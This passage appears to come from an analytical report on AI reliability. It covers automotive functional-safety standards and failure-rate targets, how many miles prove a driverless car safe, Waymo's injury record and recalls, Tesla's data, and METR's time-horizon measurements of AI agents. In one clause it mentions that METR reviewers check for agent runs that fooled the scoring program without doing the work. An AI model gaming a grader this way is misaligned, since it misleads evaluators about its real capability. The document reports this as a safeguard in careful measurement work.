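| Levels 4 and 5: the car needs no driver, in some or all conditions | ASIL D | ASIL D |

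Every row has the same power failure and the same possible crash. An attentive driver takes the wheel, so the hazard is easy to control, but a car with no driver has nobody to regain control. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after an alert, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 meters in 0.7 seconds and 280 meters in 10 seconds.

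For a sudden shutdown, a Level 2 system qualifies for ASIL B only if its design ensures that the driver keeps watching the road. Becker and colleagues rated designs that don't ensure this separately, because of reports that drivers were misusing such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual.

Preventing a car from steering too far requires ASIL D even with an attentive driver, so removing the driver does not raise the required level. Human supervision justifies a weaker requirement only for errors that the human can notice and correct in time.

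The move from ASIL B to ASIL D is partly a matter of judgment. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability in highly automated cars, and Becker and colleagues chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5 as the most conservative option. The stricter hardware target also doesn't fully make up for the missing driver. It makes failures ten times rarer, but removing the driver can make harm 100 times more likely when a failure occurs. According to the standard's guidance, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid the harm. If the hardware fails once in ten million hours, the ASIL B limit, and 1% of drivers can't cope, harm follows about once in a billion hours. At the ASIL D limit, with no driver and no other protection, it follows once in 100 million hours.

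ASIL D does bring other safeguards, including stricter development methods and better fault detection. A car that can't rely on its driver also needs a different design. With an attentive driver, a lane-keeping system can handle a fault by warning the driver and switching itself off. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that handing back control immediately may no longer be safe at higher levels of automation. The car then has to keep steering after the first fault. Two controllers can detect a disagreement and switch off, but continuing to steer usually takes three controllers that vote or two self-checking units. A Raytheon study of vehicle automation similarly found that reliability requirements rose considerably at each stage, and that meeting them took so many backups and diagnostics that the vehicle became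 highly complex.

### What the failure rates leave out

These hardware calculations cover random failures, such as a worn contact or a memory bit flipped by radiation. Texas Instruments, for instance, bases its chip calculations on the neutron radiation at sea level in New York City. Such calculations leave out design faults. The IEC's list of causes of dangerous failure includes wrong specifications, missing safety requirements, software errors and human error, none of which has a wear-out rate that an engineer can look up.

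For software, IEC 61508 instead recommends development methods, with more rigorous ones at higher levels. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd, because a safety function's numerical reliability requirement implies one for the software that helps carry it out, yet the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets it. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had done so.

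Good methods reduce faults. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that one specialist company reached 0.04 defects per thousand lines on a 100,000-line smart-card project, which still leaves about four defects. He also argues that nobody has reliably shown that following a development-process model improves the product, although mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of error.

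Some engineers assume a tiny failure rate for the software in their calculations. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows how this can mislead them. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup fail together. C has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and the backup 1 in 100. If the engineers assume that the program practically never fails, C looks like the only problem. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, the joint failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times that of C. The optimistic assumption would lead them to spend money on C rather than on the more likely failure.

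### Systems that work as designed and still cause harm

A lane-keeping camera might follow a line of fresh tar instead of a faded lane marking and steer the car out of its lane, even though no component has broken and the program runs as written. ISO 26262 does not address the "nominal performance" of such systems, according to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*. Owners' complaints suggest that nominal performance matters, but the evidence is weak. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) reviewed only 12 complaints about lane-keeping systems, all from drivers with no special expertise. Most of those that gave a cause pointed to the software's algorithm.

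ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for the conditions or when people foreseeably misuse it. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as tar lines or low sun, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. They improve the system or restrict its use to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and use varied testing and road driving to find unknown ones. They must also set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and decide how much testing would support a claim that the system meets it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) examines these issues for a Level 3 highway system.

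This kind of failure is more relevant to AI, because a neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow is usually running on healthy hardware.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and updated to a third edition in 2023, sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls for them to address and requires them to keep checking after release that their assumptions hold. This approach suits new technology, but the strength of the safety case depends heavily on how critically an independent reviewer reads it.

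ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their training and test data suit the conditions it will operate in, and monitor it in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish guidance before it has agreed on a full standard.

Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, and their uses by how directly they affect a safety function. A model that helps engineers write tests needs less scrutiny than one that decides when to shut down a reactor. For models that engineers can't fully verify, the report discusses supervision by a conventional system, like the monitors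 that aircraft designers can use. A technical report contains no binding requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would contain them.

### Claiming a level from past operation

A company may want to use a program with a long, failure-free record in a safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much failure-free operation the program would need for the company to claim each level with 95% confidence.

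| Level claimed | Demands without failure | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million |

These figures follow from the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the program needs about 50% more operation.

Claims about failures per demand are much easier to test than claims about failures per hour. According to Ashmore, 4.61 million successful tests are enough to support a failure rate of one in a million demands at 99% confidence. His team's test software ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, so it could finish them in about four hours. Supporting a rate of one failure in a million hours would take 4.61 million hours of testing.

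Past operation counts as evidence of reliability only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones, each trial to be independent of those before it, the chance of failure to stay constant, and every failure to have been detected. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours without failure, over three times the figure in the table. The operating system keeps information in memory as it runs, so only a whole run from startup to shutdown could count as one trial. The full timed sequence of inputs in such a run will almost never recur, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that future use will match the record.

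The inputs must be identical because even a small difference can matter a great deal. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the program can fail despite a spotless record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

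The method works best for simple protection functions that start from the same state each time, read a short burst of inputs, act and reset. Some nuclear protection systems fit this description, but an AI agent does not if it carries notes from one task to the next, receives model updates and makes mistakes nobody notices.

### Required rates across industries

Nuclear and railway regulators use numerical targets too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Across the roughly 400 reactors operating worldwide, that rate would allow one such accident about every 25 years on average. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed a target ten times stricter for new plants. European Union railway rules limit a technical failure that could directly kill many people to one occurrence per billion operating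 hours, the same figure as for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

| Use | What the limit applies to | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant shutdown, SIL 3 | Failure of one safety function when needed | Below 10⁻³ | Per demand |
| Plant shutdown, SIL 4 | Failure of one safety function when needed | Below 10⁻⁴ | Per demand |
| Continuous industrial control, SIL 4 | Dangerous failure of one safety function | Below 10⁻⁸ | Per hour |
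| Car, ASIL D | Random hardware failures that defeat one safety goal | Below 10⁻⁸ | Per operating hour |
| Railway | One technical failure that could directly kill many people | 10⁻⁹ | Per operating hour |
| Airliner | One catastrophic failure condition | About 10⁻⁹ | Per flight hour |
| Existing nuclear reactor | Core damage from all causes in the analysis | 10⁻⁴ | Per reactor-year |
| New nuclear reactor | Core damage from all causes in the analysis | 10⁻⁵ | Per reactor-year |

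The nuclear limit of 10⁻⁴ per year is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but it covers a whole plant, while the airliner limit covers one failure condition among perhaps a hundred. Even specialists can easily confuse the units. Green Hills Software lists the per-demand ranges under a "per hour" heading. If those ranges were per hour, the SIL 3 limit would allow nearly nine dangerous failures a year.

If a shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands and is needed once every ten years, an accident will happen about once in 100,000 years. An AI agent with the same error rate that makes 100 safety-critical decisions an hour will make a dangerous error about once every 100 hours. That error rate is a thousand times the highest hourly failure rate IEC 61508 allows at its lowest safety integrity level.

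## Driverless cars: the "march of nines" and the crash record

Car safety standards limit how often hardware may fail, but not how often a driverless car may misjudge a gap in traffic. The evidence on such errors comes from robotaxis, which have now driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Their record makes it possible to check how quickly they became reliable and how total harm changed as they drove more.

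### What Karpathy claimed

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready. It took much longer, he said, because a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines while he worked there, from 2017 to 2022, and had more to go.

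If each nine takes an amount of work k, the total work needed to reach an error rate p is

work = k × log₁₀(1/p)

Going from 90% to 99% success removes nine errors in every 100 tries. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes the same work but removes only nine in every 100,000. Users therefore notice less improvement from each successive step, even though each one cuts the error rate tenfold.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, a team working at a steady pace cuts the error rate tenfold at regular intervals. It can then keep up with exponential growth in the number of actions and the harm per error, provided that growth is slow enough. The claim is easy to misremember as each nine taking as much work as all the earlier ones together. The work per nine would then run 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so five nines would take 16 units of work instead of five, and ten nines would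 take 512 instead of ten. Each nine after the second would take the team twice as long as the one before, and it would eventually fall behind any exponential growth.

Karpathy was speaking from experience and gave no measurements. He wasn't sure whether the number at Tesla was two nines or three.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Data from Tesla drivers give a rough test. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, estimated how quickly AI systems have improved in several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (when the system stops driving and the person takes over) as success at an hour-long task.

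The distances between disengagements came from a website that collects surveys and readings from two tracking apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements strike at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to 50% when

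t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements therefore has a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. Each added nine requires a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, which would take about five and a half years at that pace. Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years would mean one every 20 to 30 months, two to three times as fast. Owners' data don't support the faster pace, though he and METR may have had different periods and kinds of error in mind.

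They do fit the pattern he describes. METR saw no sign that exponential progress was slowing in any field it examined, including driving. But METR measured progress over time, while Karpathy's claim is about work. If Tesla put more engineers and computing power into each successive nine, then each nine took more work than the last, even if progress over time was regular. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how much effort it spent.

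The data also have a selection problem, because owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. They can also take over because they are nervous or in a hurry, not just because the car is about to make a mistake. METR treats its estimates as noisy and thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to estimate its horizon in the same way.

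### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Disengagements are common enough to count on an ordinary commute. Deaths are far rarer. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no worse. With no deaths at all, the rule of three gives the answer:

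3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and supports only the claim that the cars are no worse than people; other claims require more miles.

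| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is better than the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended simulations, limited pilot programs and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

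Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since run something like a very large pilot program, carrying paying passengers in cars with no human driver. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to the company, and Waymo (2026) puts the current pace at more than four million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

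The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it doesn't pass their test, because people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second car then hit the rider, who died. Neither crash suggests a mistake by the Waymo, but both count because the human death rate also includes people whom somebody else hit.

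With two deaths on the record, the same method requires about 580 million miles to show a rate no worse than the human one. Waymo will reach that distance around the end of 2027, and it will be enough if nobody else dies before then. A large advantage is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have about an 87% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. Confirming a 20% advantage would take the 11 billion miles in the table, or more than 50 years of driving at Waymo's current pace.

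Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to compare death rates, and reports deaths together with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and replaying old crashes cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds.

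All these calculations assume that the cars and their use stay the same, as Strigini notes in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo pools miles from many software releases in several cities. If only the current release counted, there would be much less evidence. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, a release that stayed in use for 11 weeks would cover 22 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles could show only that the death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate.

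### Waymo's injury record

Injury crashes are common enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo published its first large comparison in December 2023, after 7.1 million miles without a driver. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.78 for human drivers. Its later updates give the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together let readers calculate the underlying counts.

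| Miles driven without a human driver | Waymo injury crashes | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Crashes avoided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (published December 2023) | 3 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | About 155 | About 862 | 707 | 82% |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | About 183 | About 1,024 | 841 | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, miles driven (N in the expected harm calculation) grew 38-fold and injury crashes grew about 61-fold. The chance of an injury crash per mile (p) showed no clear fall, and Waymo's relative advantage barely changed. Total harm from Waymo's driving therefore rose, and so did the harm avoided if people would otherwise have driven the same miles.

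The injury crash rate appears to have risen from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles, but the earlier rate is based on only three crashes, too few to establish an increase. Three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles, so the original 85% could have been anything from about 56% to 97%. The later figure of 82% is slightly lower but much better established.

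The human benchmark changed too, from 2.78 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo did most of its early driving in Phoenix and later added busier places. It also began to weight the human figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Both changes affect the benchmark because human crash rates vary so much by place.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
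|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from city to city than human drivers' rate does. If Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its overall advantage would shrink even if the software stayed the same. A percentage that stays level for two and a half years can therefore hide changes in both the cars and the places where they drive.

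Crashes that set off an airbag give a clearer sign of progress. Waymo reports that its cars had been in 34 of them after 71.1 million miles, a rate of 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the rate over all miles was 0.29, which works out to about 80 crashes. About 46 of those happened in the 200 million miles since the earlier count, a rate of 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, which is about a third of a nine. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but changes in where the cars drove or in how Waymo counts crashes may account for part of it.

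Progress on injuries may be slow partly because the car could not have prevented many of the remaining crashes. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the count was 88, compared with 169 expected. A car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, so even perfect software would not prevent every crash. The march of nines describes only the system's own errors, but crash counts also include crashes caused by other people.

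Waymo's crashes are also less severe. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, three against the 58 expected from human drivers. About 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers are that serious, compared with fewer than 2% of Waymo's. The average cost per error, C, has therefore fallen along with the error rate. With only three serious crashes, the data would fit a reduction anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases when it can't obtain the police report in time, and two such cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

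At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo can expect between two and three injury crashes a week. If the fleet drove ten times as far at the same rate, it would have about 27 a week, which is about 124 fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance. To keep the number at its present level, Waymo would need to cut its crash rate tenfold, which is another full nine of reliability, and its injury record so far doesn't suggest that it is close to doing so.

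### How fair is the comparison with people?

All these percentages come from Waymo, which has an interest in the results, but it makes them fairly easy to check. US rules require it to report crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes its mileage, the list of crashes it counted and the benchmark data. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said the results were consistent across locations and the method took the difficulties of comparison seriously.

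One of those difficulties is that drivers don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and the true share may differ in San Francisco or Phoenix, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo's advantage is at least as large for airbag deployments and serious injuries, where the benchmarks aren't adjusted.

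The choice of unit can distort the comparison more. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the national rate is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the national crash rate instead would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is. The comparison with Kalra and Paddock's death rate has a similar flaw, because that rate counts people killed per mile, not vehicles in fatal crashes.

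A more serious objection is that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. Beating that average shows that Waymo is safer than the current mix of drivers and cars, but not that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive person driving a new car, which is the alternative many passengers actually have. Waymo says it can't calculate a benchmark for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

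The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with claims for human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Insurers pay claims largely according to who is liable, so claims reflect Waymo's own mistakes more closely than a count of all crashes does. But Waymo took part in the research, and the drivers of newer cars used for comparison may include drunk drivers.

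The benchmark also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. It doesn't adjust separately for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo's current cities also get almost no snow. A company that expands from easy conditions to harder ones can't assume it will keep the same safety advantage.

More travel could offset some of the benefit. Waymo argues that its service would increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case, because a Waymo mile carries about 18% of the human injury crash rate. Replacing one human-driven mile therefore reduces injury crashes unless it leads to more than 5.6 Waymo miles. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, the trip replaces no driving and adds to total harm. The miles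 that robotaxis drive empty between passengers also add to it. Without knowing which trips the service replaces, nobody can say exactly how many of the 841 avoided crashes would have happened without it.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi record is much harder to judge. The company began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It kept the crash descriptions in its early reports to NHTSA confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but couldn't tell whether a robotaxi had driven into something or been bumped in traffic.

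When the employee stops the car in time, the error also stays out of the crash record. Crashes with a monitor on board therefore reflect the combined performance of the car and the monitor. To estimate the car's own error rate, Tesla would have to publish how often monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't. METR's data on personal cars has the same limitation, because drivers supervise those cars.

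Human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's figures, so Tesla's robotaxis would need to drive about 900,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash to show that they are no worse. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, at 0.17 per million miles, so the same test would take about 18 million miles. A small fleet can drive 900,000 miles fairly quickly, but doing so without an injury crash would give almost no evidence about its rate of serious-injury crashes.

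### The school buses

In the United States, drivers in both directions must usually stop when a school bus turns on its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report defects. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. Combined with the existing feature, the new predictions could cause a car waiting beside a school bus to wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past the stop arm to clear the road.

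Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known case to September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. It filed a formal recall in December.

None of these violations caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash rates. The lack of collisions may have been due to luck as well as skill. The cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, but a child who runs out from behind one leaves very little time to brake. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. A fault that appears only near school buses is rare per mile, but a fleet that size encounters school buses every weekday.

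The fix did not end the problem. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and told NHTSA that five had occurred after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout took another 12 days. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to.

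A violation on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the preliminary findings of federal accident investigators. Human drivers did no better, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the car had stopped correctly, and the error came from the remote assistant, who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. The NTSB is investigating this incident together with similar ones in Austin, including one two days later.

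Karpathy had warned about hidden helpers of this kind in his interview with Patel. He suspected that robotaxi companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them, though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Waymo says that remote staff give its cars information in unusual situations and that an outside audit found its program in line with good industry practice. The Austin case shows that when a car asks for help, its reliability also depends on the answers it gets.

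The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period since March includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only the violations that somebody noticed and reported.

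NHTSA is separately investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica. A child ran into the road from between queuing cars, and a Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. In the statistics, the crash is one of about 183 injury crashes and has the same weight as a minor bump that left a passenger with a sore neck.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including the traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections across the city and stayed there, blocking traffic, and the company suspended service that evening.

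The software was programmed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm what its sensors had detected. These requests normally arrived a few at a time, but during the power cut so many arrived together that staff couldn't answer them quickly, and cars waited in the road for replies.

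This can happen abruptly. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive ten, so every car gets a quick reply. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour 1,800 requests are waiting. The backlog forms because the cars all meet dark traffic lights at once, even though each car is no more likely than before to need help at any one of them.

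A crash rate per million miles reflects almost nothing of an evening when many cars stall at once, because stalled cars injure few people directly and one evening has little effect on an average over 271 million miles. The harm also grows faster than the number of stalled cars. Other drivers can steer around one stopped robotaxi, but dozens can block the routes that fire engines need, and these cars stalled together because their errors shared a cause.

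Human drivers also cope badly with intersections where the traffic lights are out, but each decides separately when to go, whereas Waymo's cars share software and remote staff. A larger fleet needs enough staff for the hour when the most cars need help, and hiring them would use up part of the money saved by removing drivers. Waymo could instead make the cars rely less on confirmation from staff, but then it would matter more that the software is right the first time.

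### Floods and freeways

Two recalls in 2026 involved harder driving conditions. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA warned that they could then drive into the water and lose control. In the other recall, NHTSA said the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed.

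Waymo had no finished software fix for either fault when NHTSA acknowledged the recalls. Its immediate response was to drive less in dangerous conditions. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because of the floods, and restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones. These changes reduced how often the cars encountered the hazards, but did not make them better at judging standing water or recognizing a closed lane. A robotaxi company can impose such limits within days because it owns every car and controls where each one goes.

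## Long software tasks: how the horizon shrinks when more reliability is asked for

A robotaxi's exposure can be counted in miles, because one mile of city driving is much like another, but software work has no comparable unit. One request may take a person two minutes and the next two days, and an agent that handles the short one easily may fail at the long one. METR therefore rates agents by time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later applied to other fields, including Tesla's self-driving.

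The headline figure is the 50% horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Few people would let an agent change a payment system unsupervised with a 50% chance of failure. They would want to know its horizon at 99% reliability or better, which is far shorter, and estimates of how much shorter can differ twentyfold.

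### How METR measures a horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to AI agents and to professionals with about five years' experience on average. A program scores each result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, each typically with about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

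Each agent then attempts every task six times. Reviewers check for runs that fooled the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set S to 0.8, which gives

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

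If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had roughly this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's professionals came to each task fresh, so a "two-hour" task is one that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less.

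### The longest horizons rest on few tasks

On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at around five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of about three hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

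Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, the horizon would take more than a year to grow from 5.3 to 66 hours. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more when METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The following month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning the best agents passed so many of its tasks that it could hardly distinguish between them.

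*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of METR's newer evaluations. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but agents did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked agents to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help to measure 50% horizons, but they help much less with 99% horizons, which depend on how often agents fail at short tasks.

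The growth rate of horizons depends on the period measured. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates that they grow tenfold a year, or double every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but Newsroom America still gives a doubling time of four months. The calculations below use the four-month figure.

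### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, λ. For every minute of work that a person would need, it has the same chance of failing, however far it has already come. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, just as a Tesla's chance of avoiding a disengagement fell with driving time:

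S(t) = e^(−λt)

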